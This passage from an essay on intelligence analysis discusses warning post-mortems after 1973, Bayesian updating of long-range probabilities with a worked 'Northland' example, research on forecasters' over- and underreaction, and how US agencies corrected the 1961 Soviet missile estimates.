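Analysts at that member's agency had just published a similarly alarming memorandum. A day or so earlier, all the main agencies, including that one, had agreed on a much calmer paper. The memorandum did not mention that paper, and readers in the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House were confused or indignant. One official cabled his superior abroad to ignore the memorandum because it rested on mistaken evidence.

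Colby asked for another post-mortem, this time for the head of the agency alone. The reviewers recommended that the heads of agencies send a challenged NIE back to its analysts rather than amend it themselves based on information they had first heard at the meeting. They also proposed that any memorandum contradicting a recent joint paper carry a notice of the contradiction. Shryock wrote with regret that neither proposal was adopted. US analysts had no formal duty to explain changed judgements until decades later.

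The 1973 review had more effect on how warnings were delivered. In 1974 the agencies introduced the Alert Memorandum, a short warning paper that they could agree on by secure telephone and hand directly to senior officials. They had issued more than twenty by the summer of 1975. Kissinger had reportedly complained that a warning was not a warning unless it reached him. But a faster channel would not have helped in October 1973, because the analysts were offering reassurance and had no warning to send.

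### The hindsight objection

Reviewers know the outcome, so they can pick out the reports that pointed to war and underrate the ones that did not. The CIA's *Post-Mortem on Middle East War*, a set of papers from October 1973 on how to run the review, gives direct evidence of this risk. The staff at first listed only the more positive signs of an attack, and noted that the negative ones were "not so easily listed". Egyptian forces had been in position along the canal for years, and analysts saw the activity of late September as a near-copy of earlier exercises, so someone who discounted it was relying on real experience.

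The information was also harder to use than a reviewer's chronology suggests. Keeley (2023) thinks the intercepted messages that analysts received before the war were probably rawer than those of later years, and so harder to piece together. The reviewers conceded that the evidence was inconclusive, and that what seemed clear in December "did not, could not, seem so clear then". Penney adds that analysts debated the possibility of war, contrary to the usual story that they ignored it.

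The CIA's director of current intelligence, whose office produced the daily reports, raised a different objection. He did not want amateurs to conduct post-mortems on professionals, and preferred a committee of officers who had been directly involved. Shryock thought such officers would be tempted to shift the blame or deny there had been a problem. Both men had an interest in the arrangement they favored. Shryock's reviewers included former analysts who had not worked on the subject under review, which seems a reasonable compromise.

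Merrick's success in 1973 is weaker evidence than is often assumed that everyone else should have listened to him. One correct forecast at better-than-even odds proves little, since a coin toss would do almost as well. His reasoning is more impressive than his odds, because he also anticipated Sadat's motive and the oil embargo. Even so, an official who read the memorandum in May could not have known that it would turn out better than the Near East office's rebuttal.

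The objection does not apply to the criticism that analysts failed to deal with their own earlier work, which would be valid even if Egypt had not attacked. On 4 October an editor could have put the NIE next to the draft Watch Report and asked whether the June meetings had given Sadat anything, whether he might fight a war he expected to lose, and why the answer had changed since May. None of these questions required knowing that Egypt would attack on 6 October. Similarly, British officials in March 1982 could have compared the Argentine statements with the conditions in the July 1981 assessment. Franks's committee tried to judge the officials by what they knew at the time, and still found the lack of a new assessment surprising.

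The choice of cases is harder to correct for, because Shryock's office reviewed mostly failures. Its only paper on an intelligence success was also the only paper anyone asked for. These four cases therefore cannot show how often analysts should trust a long-range warning over calmer reports that come later. To estimate that, someone would also have to collect the warnings that analysts let lapse and that predicted a war, coup or test that never happened.

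## How far new reports should move a long-range probability

An analyst can move an earlier probability part of the way toward what a new report suggests, rather than choosing between the two. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

Suppose the latest annual assessment gives a 10% chance that a country, Northland, is secretly working on nuclear weapons. Then an engineer from Northland tells a diplomat that his institute has sent uranium specialists to a closed site.

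The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, because the programme exists in one case for every nine in which it doesn't. The analyst multiplies these odds by the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the programme exists than if it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the analyst would expect a report of this kind in one month out of 7 if the programme existed, and in about one month out of 21 if it did not, because of rumours and mistakes. The report is then three times as likely if the programme exists, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 3 out of 12, or 25%.

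A ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the programme, or a probability of 75%, only if the programme was as likely as not to begin with. It is easy to mistake the ratio for the odds and so drop the standing judgement without noticing.

Suppose a programme would have a 40% chance of producing a weapon within five years, and Northland has almost no chance of producing one without a programme. Raising the probability that a programme exists from 10% to 25% then raises the forecast of a weapon from 4% to 10%. The engineer's story affects only the probability that a programme exists. A report that Northland's centrifuges keep breaking might lower the 40% without changing the 25%.

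### Reports with a common origin

A week later, an allied service reports that uranium specialists have moved to a closed site. An analyst who treats this as independent evidence and applies another likelihood ratio of 3 gets odds of 9 to 9, or 50%.

But the allied service heard the story from the same engineer, so the weight of the second report depends on how likely the service was to pass the story on, given that the engineer was already telling it. Say the chance is 70% if the programme exists, because the service may have done some checking, and 60% if it doesn't. The second report then has a ratio of 70 to 60, or about 1.17. The two reports have a joint ratio of 3.5, and the probability is 28%.

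| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing judgement | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The engineer's story | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Both reports, wrongly treated as independent | 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Both reports, with their common origin taken into account | 3.5 | 3.5 to 9 | 28% |
| No reports at all for twelve months | 0.28 | 0.28 to 9 | 3% |

A third copy of the story, counted in the same careless way, would raise the estimate to 75%. The daily briefs on Iraq probably misled some readers in this way through repetition alone.

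An analyst can also double count by updating on evidence that the standing judgement already includes. If the drafters of the annual assessment knew in January that the specialists had moved, a March report of the move has a ratio close to 1 and the estimate should stay at about 10%. The assessment's cut-off date for evidence helps analysts avoid this error, though a report that looks new can describe an old event.

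### Months without a report

A month without a report is also evidence, although nobody writes an item about it. If the programme exists, six months out of seven should pass without a report like the engineer's, compared with 20 out of 21 if it doesn't. The ratio for a quiet month is therefore 6/7 divided by 20/21, which is 0.9.

One quiet month lowers the estimate from 10% to 9.1%, a change that few people would bother to report. Twelve quiet months have a joint ratio of 0.9¹², or 0.28, and lower the estimate to about 3%. (A forecast with a deadline also falls because less time remains.) It takes between ten and eleven quiet months to offset one story like the engineer's. An office that revises its estimate only when a report comes in will raise it after each threat report but miss the decreases from quiet months.

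The ratio of 0.9 applies only if collectors are still looking as hard as before. If they have moved to other work, as may have happened with India before its 1974 test, a lack of reports is weak evidence about the programme.

Quiet months, like reports, can have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that Northland would hide a programme so well that reports would be no more common than if it had no programme. If it hid the programme less well, each quiet month would have a ratio of 0.8. The first quiet month still has an average ratio of 0.9, but a quiet year now has a ratio of 0.53 rather than 0.28, and the estimate falls only to 5.6%. The estimate will never fall much below 5%, however long the quiet lasts, because quiet months are as likely with a well-hidden programme as with none.

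### Where the ratios come from

The figures of one in 7 and one in 21 are invented. A working analyst might estimate them from a file of past reports, if one exists. The file has to include false alarms, because an office that only has records of engineers who told the truth can estimate the first figure but not the second, and the analyst needs both to calculate the ratio.

When an event has no precedent, the analyst has no past cases to count and must estimate how often such a report would appear with a programme and how often without one. Most people find the second estimate harder because they have spent their time thinking about the danger.

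Fabricators can supply details, as Curveball did, so a detailed report can seem more conclusive than it is. If a report of this quality is a tenth as likely to appear when its claim is false as when it is true, its likelihood ratio is 10.

The analyst should also work out how much the new estimate depends on the guessed inputs. If the engineer's ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6, the new estimate could range from 14% to 40%. If the ratio is 3 but the standing judgement could reasonably have been anywhere from 5% to 20%, the range is 14% to 43%. "About 25%, with low confidence" fairly describes either range. Spending an hour on the engineer's access to the site would narrow the range more than doing the multiplication more carefully.

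Uncertainty about the ratio doesn't excuse double counting, though. The mistaken 50% lies outside both ranges.

### Do people move too far or not far enough?

Psychologists have found that people both underreact and overreact to new evidence. In experiments in the 1960s, people changed their estimates in the right direction but by too little. In the 1970s, experimenters found that people drew strong conclusions from small samples. More recent work has looked at which conditions lead to each mistake.

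Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how people judge whether something has changed. A computer drew balls from an urn of mostly red balls, and before each draw it might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. The subjects knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch, so every judgment had a correct answer.

In the first of three experiments, 40 people at the University of Chicago played 18 rounds of ten draws each and estimated the probability of a switch after every draw. The steadiest and noisiest condition had a 2% chance of a switch before each draw and urns split 60 to 40. In that condition, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 5.6 points but raised it by 2.2. In the least stable and clearest condition, with a 20% chance of a switch and urns split 90 to 10, it should have raised the estimate by 23.1 points but raised it by 11.6.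 People moved too little in 11 of the 12 conditions, and they fell furthest short when the evidence was clearest.

Some of this could have been random error, since someone whose correct answer is near 100% can only err by answering too low. So for the second experiment, with 32 students, Massey and Wu chose sequences of balls that justified nearly the same final probability in every condition. The students' answers still tended to be too high in the steady, noisy conditions and too low in the unstable, clear ones.

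In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct answer. When changes of urn were rarest and the colours were least informative, the students first bet on blue when the chance that the urn had changed was only about 11%. When changes were most frequent and the colours were most informative, they waited until that chance was about 90%.

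Massey and Wu call this system neglect. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) describes it as giving too much weight to signals and too little to the system that produces them. An analyst therefore risks overreacting to a rumour from a country that has been stable for decades, and underreacting when good sources report a change during a crisis.

The experiments do not show whether analysts overreact or underreact in general. The subjects moved too little overall in the first experiment and changed their minds too often in the third. They also knew how reliable the signals were and how often the urn changed, while an analyst has to guess both.

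### Weak and strong evidence

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler mainly varied the strength of a single piece of evidence, whereas Massey and Wu varied the whole environment. Augenblick and colleagues told 500 people online that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability. Each person saw a card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that the deck was the green one. The researchers varied the mix of suits in 16 steps, so that the card gave anything from almost no information to a likelihood ratio of about 20.

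People overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The change came where the correct answer was 64%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. They treated the very weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. The researchers measured strength by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because on that scale independent pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying. If *S* is the true strength, the typical subject acted as if it were

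0.88 × *S*^0.76.

On this curve, people would treat a ratio of 20 as about 7.6 and the engineer's ratio of 3 as 2.6, and so estimate 22% instead of 25% after the engineer's report. But they would treat each quiet month as 0.85 instead of 0.9, and after a year of quiet months their estimate would be 1.6% instead of 3%.

The last figure extrapolates far beyond the experiment. The subjects started from even odds, not 10%, and when they saw three cards at once, they gave too little weight to the number of cards. Twelve quiet months might therefore affect a real analyst less than the curve suggests. The result for single reports is more secure. Subjects could also pay to see cards, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Analysts may make the same mistake when choosing between one expensive piece of collection and several cheap ones.

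Augenblick and colleagues examined prices from more than 20,000 sporting events and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index to see whether people do the same when more money is at stake. They could not observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time left before the outcome instead. Today's news is weak evidence of where the index will be in three months but strong evidence of where it will be tomorrow. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. For the options, the shift from too much to too little came about two weeks before they expired.

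If analysts behave like traders, they will tend to overreact to each day's news when updating an annual assessment and underreact when updating a forecast for next week. It is reasonable to watch for this, but this study included no analysts, and market prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs.

### Small steps

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed 515 people from the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. These people worked alone on 481 questions about events such as wars, elections and treaties, and could revise their forecasts whenever they liked. The researchers measured each person's forecasting habits on half of that person's questions and accuracy on the other half. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Zero is perfect,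 two is the worst possible score, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

People who revised often and in small steps scored 0.29, and people who revised rarely and in large steps scored 0.43. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, about 20 points apart, while superforecasters made five, about 11 points apart.

It would be a mistake to tell analysts to move in small steps because of this, and Atanasov and colleagues warn against that advice. Forecasters who took small steps did so mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with steps up to 30% smaller, the final scores got worse by up to 4%. Making the steps 20 to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%.

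It is safer to conclude that forecasters should revise often. Those who did were no more accurate than others at the start of a question but were more accurate by the end, and they opened more news links. Forecasters who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate, so reaffirming an existing forecast does not replace reconsidering it.

The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment in which the organisers gave a random half of the forecasters an hour of training. The training covered base rates (how often similar events have happened), combining sources and updating, but didn't recommend small revisions. The trained group became 8 to 10% more accurate, and its revisions were 12% smaller. Better first estimates probably explain much of this.

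Half the questions closed within 81 days, and most concerned situations that developed gradually. Where a single event can transform the outlook, as a nuclear test would for Northland, an analyst has to be ready to change the probability by a very large amount. Atanasov and colleagues note that US intelligence training stresses the danger of underreacting, which might lead analysts to overreact. An office can check its past revisions to see which of these errors it makes.

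### Three tests of past revisions

In a sound forecast, today's probability equals the probability the analyst expects to give at the next update. If the analyst on Northland expects to put the chance at 15% next month, the analyst should put it at 15% today, because whatever justifies the rise is already known.

A good forecast of a rare danger should drift down most of the time and occasionally jump. Starting from 10%, the chance of another report like the engineer's next month is about 5.7%, and it would raise the estimate to 25%. The other 94.3% of the time, the month is quiet and the estimate falls to 9.1%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 10%.

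In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a second test, for correlation between successive revisions. A forecaster whose rises tend to be followed by more rises is probably responding to news too gradually, while one whose rises tend to be followed by falls is overreacting and then reversing. The average product of each revision and the next, taken over many forecasts, should be close to zero.

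This check needs many forecasts. In a quiet year the Northland estimate falls twelve times in a row, so the product of every two consecutive changes is positive and the analyst appears to be updating too slowly. A sound forecaster will have many years like that. They are offset by the few years in which a small fall precedes a big jump, which gives one large negative product.

The third test compares how much a forecast moves with how much the forecaster learns. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) define movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, *p*. They define uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. They prove that a sound forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives.

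They illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or zero, and the movement is 5/16. The first coin is equally likely to land either way, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

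Suppose an agency's estimates for Northland's programme were 10, 40, 15, 45 and 10%, then 0% when inspectors established that there was no programme. The changes were 30, 25, 30, 35 and 10 points. Written as decimals and squared, they are 0.09, 0.0625, 0.09, 0.1225 and 0.01, for a total movement of 0.375. Uncertainty fell from 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) to zero, so the agency's estimates moved about four times as much as a sound forecaster's would on average.

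A sound forecaster can still have a run this eventful, perhaps because a credible defector arrived and then recanted, and the same thing happened with another. Movement is never negative and must average 0.09 for a sound forecaster who starts at 10%, so such a forecaster can reach 0.375 in at most 24% of cases. To reject a single series at the usual 5% level, Augenblick and Rabin would first require a movement of 1.8, which they then tighten to 1.64. They think even their tightened limits are too cautious, but 0.375 is far below 1.64.

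Too little movement in a single series is even weaker evidence of faulty updating. In the quiet year, every update to the Northland estimate was correct, yet its movement was only about 0.0004 while the uncertainty fell by 0.06.

The remedy is to pool many series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. Sound series that start at 10% contribute 0.09 each on average, so an office would need about 33 finished ones. The question has to stay the same throughout each series. A forecast for "the next twelve months" covers a different period in each edition, so the office can't treat its successive values as one series.

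Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 questions from the same tournaments, and found that the forecasters moved their forecasts 20% more than they should have, on average. This seems to contradict Atanasov and colleagues' finding that slightly larger steps would have improved the final forecasts.

Forecasters can revise their estimates too much and still end up too close to 50% if they underweight their own earlier estimates. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people with this habit. Their beliefs move too much because they follow the latest news, but are too moderate on average because they give too little weight to what they learned earlier. Nobody has shown that this explains the tournament results, but it matches what happened in Washington in 1973, when the October bulletins did not address the spring warnings.

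### Are the numbers too precise?

Like the colleagues whom Kent called poets, some analysts will object that a figure like 28% is more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. There may never have been a case quite like Northland's, and on this view it makes no sense to give a probability for a unique event. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues trace this doubt back to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. They counter that every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it is depends on which other events it is compared with. They also report that forecasts of such events can be made more accurate, partly by giving forecasters a finer scale, which would not help if the finer distinctions were meaningless.

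*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014) provides the most direct evidence about working analysts. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and their probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They kept their probabilities closer to 50% than their record justified, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

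Those analysts could have been more accurate by giving more extreme probabilities. But the results come from one country's reports, on questions that had been settled by the time of the study, so they cannot show that anyone can distinguish a 3% chance from a 1% chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Verbal estimates do not remove the uncertainty either, and they make mistakes harder to find. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that a forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can always say that the event nearly happened or will still happen. An analyst who thinks in words can still count the engineer's story twice and move the estimate from "unlikely" to "roughly even", and no reader can find the mistake because there is no ratio to check.

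The objection is correct about the second digit. Given the doubts about the engineer, the difference between 28% and 25% has no practical significance, and the item sent to officials should give the probability as "about 25%" and include the range.

Rounding the working figure can erase small monthly changes. Suppose the analyst rounds to the nearest 5% every month and starts the next month from the rounded number. After one quiet month, 9.1% becomes 10% again. This repeats every month, so at the end of the year the estimate is still 10% when it should be 3%. The office can avoid this by keeping the exact figure in its own file and rounding only what it publishes.

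## How to correct an assessment between editions: the 1961 missile estimates

An office that keeps an exact working figure in its files also has to decide when to tell readers that the published figure is out of date. It can leave a fall from 10% to 9% for the next annual edition, but it probably needs to report a rise to 28% before then, because an official might commit money or troops based on a number that its drafters no longer believe.

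Drafters have six ways to respond to new evidence.

| Response | What readers receive | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing, or a line confirming that analysts have looked again | The estimate is still inside its published range |
| Bridging note | A short warning that the judgement is under review, and which way it will probably move | Someone has to make a decision before the agencies can agree on a new figure |
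| Supplement | A formal text that replaces some judgements and leaves the rest in force | Strong new evidence affects one part of the assessment |
| Memorandum to holders | An agreed update for everyone who has a copy of the earlier estimate | Evidence has built up, but the next full edition is months away |
| Special estimate | A new assessment of a narrow question, written at short notice | An event raises a question that the standing judgement does not cover |
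| Withdrawal | A notice to stop relying on the document | The evidence or reasoning behind its main judgements has collapsed |

The bridging note is informal, whereas supplements, memoranda to holders and special estimates are formal documents that the US agencies agree on in the same way as an ordinary NIE.

In practice, a supplement and a memorandum to holders do nearly the same job. After an October 1964 estimate of Soviet strategic forces, new evidence led the agencies to reconsider how fast the Soviet Union was deploying intercontinental missiles. The resulting update, the CIA's *Memorandum to Holders of National Intelligence Estimate 11–8–64*, covered only those missiles and looked ahead only to mid-1966. According to its scope note, readers could expect a full new estimate in late 1965.

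The National Intelligence Council describes special estimates as NIEs scheduled on short notice, usually on a narrower issue. The agencies wrote one in December 1957, after the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first two satellites. They judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might even be a crash effort. Parkinson and Potter write in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, that this judgement can be considered the start of the controversy over whether the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. The agencies settled the matter in a supplement almost four years later.

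### The estimate of June 1961

The agencies measured Soviet strength in launchers rather than missiles, because the number of launchers limits how many missiles a country can fire at once. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, dated 7 June 1961, estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 operational launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It called this estimate "a general approximation".

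The estimate was approximate because the agencies had not confirmed any launch sites outside the test range at Tyuratam. They thought they had reasonably good evidence for two to four groups of launchers, which they called complexes, but a force of 50 to 100 launchers would need ten to fifteen. They inferred the rest from the pace of the programme and from how much they had probably missed. The drafters admitted that they could not be sure whether the lack of confirmed sites meant that the Soviet Union was hiding them well or that few existed.

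Four participants rejected the main range of 50 to 100 launchers. The State Department's intelligence bureau estimated 75 to 125 and the Air Force 120 or more, while the Army and Navy thought there were no more than a few. A reader who remembered only the main range would have missed how little the participants agreed.

### Fifteen weeks of new evidence

That summer, photographs from the new CORONA satellites revealed three ICBM complexes under construction. The most advanced, at Yur'ya, was not due to be finished until early 1962. Its launch pads resembled a pair at Tyuratam that analysts believed were for a new, smaller missile. The existing ICBM was huge, depended on railways and could not stay fueled for long. Analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few launchers for it and wait for its successor.

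A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had also told his American and British contacts that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force hardly existed. The CIA circulated a report of his claims on 16 May, three weeks before the June estimate. Parkinson and Potter think his word alone could not have settled the question. One source, however well placed, was a poor basis for cutting an estimate that the agencies had argued about for years.

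The photographs justified a much bigger change. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviet Union was most likely to deploy ICBMs. Suppose ten operational complexes had been scattered at random over that territory, including one at Plesetsk, a suspected site where the evidence was still inconclusive. The chance that the other nine all lay in the unseen half would be one in 2⁹, or about 1 in 500. Soviet planners did not choose sites at random and the coverage was not perfect, so the real odds were less extreme, but the photographs were still far stronger evidence than any one informant's story.

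### The bridging note of 6 September

After East Germany closed the border in Berlin on 13 August 1961, President Kennedy needed to know how strong the Soviet Union was. His military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, asked the CIA for a memorandum. The agency's acting director, Cabell, sent him *Current Status of Soviet and Satellite Military Forces* (Cabell, 1961) on 6 September and warned that there had been no time to coordinate it with the other agencies.

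Cabell wrote that the June estimate had not formally changed, but that its figure of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". He explained that the figure assumed steady deployment of the first ICBM, and the CIA now thought the Soviet leaders had held back. He added that estimates within the government ran from "a few" to 125 and that an urgent review was under way. The CIA had become more confident of its earlier figure for medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe.

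Kennedy therefore knew the status of the old number, which way it would probably change and why, but not by how much. "Too high" would have been true whether the Soviet Union had 45 launchers or four, and those two forces posed very different threats. A provisional ceiling and a date for the agreed figure would have helped. A panel of outside scientists and weapons managers studying the same evidence reported two days later that no more than 25 launchers were operational.

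When the CIA issues a memorandum that no other agency has cleared, readers also see the CIA's opinion before the other agencies can respond. The Air Force still believed in a larger Soviet missile force and had no chance to explain why. This is probably acceptable in a crisis, provided that the writer says the memorandum has not been cleared, as Cabell did, and that the agreed text follows soon.

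### What the supplement did well

The agreed text, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), came fifteen days later and put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25. Its first sentence announced both "a sharp downward revision" in the ICBM estimate and stronger support for the medium-range estimate. This kept readers from concluding that the agencies had exaggerated every kind of Soviet missile.

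The drafters described the new evidence: the first confirmed deployment sites, the 1961 test firings and information on how the missile units were organised. Censors have since blacked out some of the sources. The drafters published the revision separately so that readers could judge the amount and quality of the information behind it. The revision came from new evidence rather than a fresh reading of the old, a distinction ODNI now requires drafters to make.

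In September the drafters kept the figure of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers and said they now held it "with greater assurance". Confirming a number is easy to neglect because nothing seems to have changed, but a defence planner in Europe could now rely on the figure more than in June. The drafters also corrected their earlier belief that these missiles belonged to mobile units, since most turned out to use fixed sites.

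The supplement referred readers back to the June estimate for Soviet aims. The agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable. Without that reference, an official might have concluded from the low count that Soviet ambitions were modest.

The drafters forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 and explained how they had reached that range. At the low end, eight complexes with eight launchers each would join a present force of about ten, making 74. At the high end, twelve such complexes would join a force of about 25, making 121. A later analyst who learned of a thirteenth complex could add eight launchers without redoing the whole estimate.

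The agencies gave no figure beyond mid-1963 because they had not yet had time to reconsider the later years using the new evidence. They did identify construction as an indicator of later growth. The Soviet Union could perhaps add 100 to 150 launchers a year from 1963, but it would have to start a major construction programme within the next year, and the agencies expected to detect it.

The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, and the drafters printed his figures and reasons after the conclusions. He believed that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 in mid-1963. The first Soviet ICBM had been ready for use for more than 18 months and worked well, so he thought the Soviet Union had probably deployed it in numbers. He also cited Moscow's aggressive foreign policy. In June he had estimated at least 120 launchers for mid-1961 and about 550 for mid-1963.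 The gap between the Air Force and the other agencies had narrowed, which readers could see only because both documents gave his numbers.

Finally, a note identified the supplement's replacement as a broader estimate due in December, which would include a summary of the new findings. Without such a note, officials can't tell whether a later estimate has included the supplement or overlooked it.

The correction became public within days, when the columnist Joseph Alsop reported in The Washington Post on 25 September that the maximum estimate had dropped from about 200 launchers to well under 50. The agreed range in June had been 50 to 100. Only the State Department's dissent had given a maximum of 200, so Alsop's report made the correction look even bigger than it was.

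### How the numbers turned out

Parkinson and Potter give the number of launchers that analysts later concluded had really existed. The supplement's first figure is for September 1961.

| | June estimate | September supplement | Air Force dissent, September | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 50–100 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 100–200 | no figure | about 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

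The corrected figure for 1961 was still too high, although part of the difference may be because the agencies included launchers at the Tyuratam test range and the later count apparently does not. The Army and Navy's earlier estimate of a "few" was the closest.

The forecast for mid-1963 was right. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (CIA, 1963), the next estimate we can check it against, also supports it, giving 105 to 120 operational launchers on 1 October 1963. The comparison is inexact because October is three months after the forecast date and the 1963 figure excludes about 15 launchers at Tyuratam. Including them brings the October total to 120 to 135, around the top of the forecast range or slightly above it.

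The estimate came close partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. The drafters had assumed that the Soviet Union would have started eight to twelve complexes by the end of 1961, but by 1963 the agencies had identified 18, all begun before December 1961, with about 220 launchers finished or under construction. The drafters also hadn't foreseen that deployment would stop in the summer and autumn of 1962, apparently for technical reasons, which kept the force small.

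The medium-range forecast was too low. The supplement predicted 350 to 450 medium- and intermediate-range launchers in 1962 or 1963, and little growth after that. By October 1963 the agencies had identified about 675 launch positions, 50 percent more than the top of the range, and admitted that they still had difficulty understanding why the Soviet Union wanted so many. The extra confidence expressed in 1961 was justified for the count of existing medium-range launchers but not for the forecast.

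### A count is easier to correct than an intention

Few analysts will have evidence as good as the agencies had in 1961. A launch complex takes about two years to build, covers many square miles and cannot move, so a satellite that misses it in June may photograph it in August. The agencies also had test data and a spy with access to secret military documents, and all three sources supported the same conclusion. Analysts had no comparable evidence of Sadat's plans in 1973 or the Argentine junta's in 1982.

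The photographs showed how many launchers existed but little about what Soviet leaders wanted, so on intentions the drafters could only repeat their earlier view. Cabell's memorandum had the same limit. He could tell Kennedy that the launcher estimate was too high, but on Berlin he expected military activity would rarely prove an intention to attack, because most signs would also fit an effort to deter or defend.

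The judgement about aims changed more slowly. By October 1963 the agencies thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to undertake large crash programmes and would keep improving its forces at a moderate pace. They dropped "as soon as practicable" only after two more years of observation, including the 1962 interruption. An analyst who amends a judgement about intentions should usually expect to make a smaller, less confident change than the agencies made to their launcher count.

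The 1961 correction is also a single case, and it is famous because it was right, so it cannot show how often a sudden revision of this size is wrong, as the last-minute warning of an Arab attack was in February 1975.

### Amending too often, or too late

Readers lose some trust in an assessment each time it is amended. In January 1960 Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by promising to find out why the CIA had changed its "yardstick" for the Soviet missile threat. A week earlier, the defence secretary had said that there was no missile gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, kept explaining that the change also reflected new evidence, but he did not convince the senators.

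The estimate that Dulles was defending forecast 350 to 450 launchers for mid-1963. Six months later, his preferred figure was 400, while other agencies preferred 200 and 700. The forecast fell to 150 to 300 in June 1961 and to 75 to 125 that September. Each change moved the forecast closer to the truth, but an official who had planned a weapons programme around one of these numbers might reasonably have wondered whether the next would also be revised.

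Frequent amendments cause practical problems too. The agencies have to negotiate each one, and readers have to compare several documents to work out which judgements are still in force. Drafters who amend at every opportunity will also end up responding to noise.

In June 1961 the agencies concluded that Soviet missiles might already be able to strike every operational base of the US bomber force. In September they saw only a limited threat to American nuclear forces, though still a grave one to some cities. Waiting for the December estimate to make this correction would have been worse, because Kennedy would have faced three more months of the Berlin crisis with the June conclusion formally in force. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credit the correction with giving the government a new basis for its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963, and with exposing Khrushchev's bluff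 as the crisis came to a head. Both are former CIA analysts writing for the agency's own historical series, so they may overstate its influence.

A workable rule is to issue a supplement when the new range no longer overlaps the old one and someone is likely to use the judgement before the next edition. The 1961 revision met both conditions. A change from 50–100 to 45–90 would not have met the first, and probably would have interested no one. For a small probability, the office could set a threshold in advance, such as a doubling or halving. Bridging notes take much less work, so the standard for issuing them can be lower. Some scientific bodies also publish regular interim texts, such as the Key Updates to the *International AI Safety Report*.

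### Withdrawing a published assessment

The agencies did not withdraw the June 1961 estimate, although its main figure was at least ten times too high. It also covered bombers, submarines and medium-range missiles, and withdrawing it would have removed judgements that were still useful. Withdrawal makes sense when so little of a document is still reliable that readers are safer without it, for example because most of it came from a fabricator.

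The 19 products that the CIA retracted or revised in February 2026 were a different case. The CIA (2026) blamed poor tradecraft and a lack of political independence. The Independent's *Trump's CIA withdraws intel reports on white nationalism and LGBT+ issues* cites a Washington Post report that the agency retracted 17 and pulled two for revision. A senior CIA official told reporters that the products dealt with subjects the agency should not cover, and that some relied on biased sources.

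The CIA published three of the assessments, with redactions, each from a different administration. The one from January 2015 was about pressure on gay and transgender activists in the Middle East and North Africa, the one from July 2020 was about contraceptive shortages in developing countries during the pandemic, and the one from October 2021 was about women who recruit for violent white extremist groups. An administration official told The New York Times that most of the unpublished ones dealt with diversity, equity and inclusion, as reported in News' *CIA retracts or revises 19 intelligence assessments* (2026).

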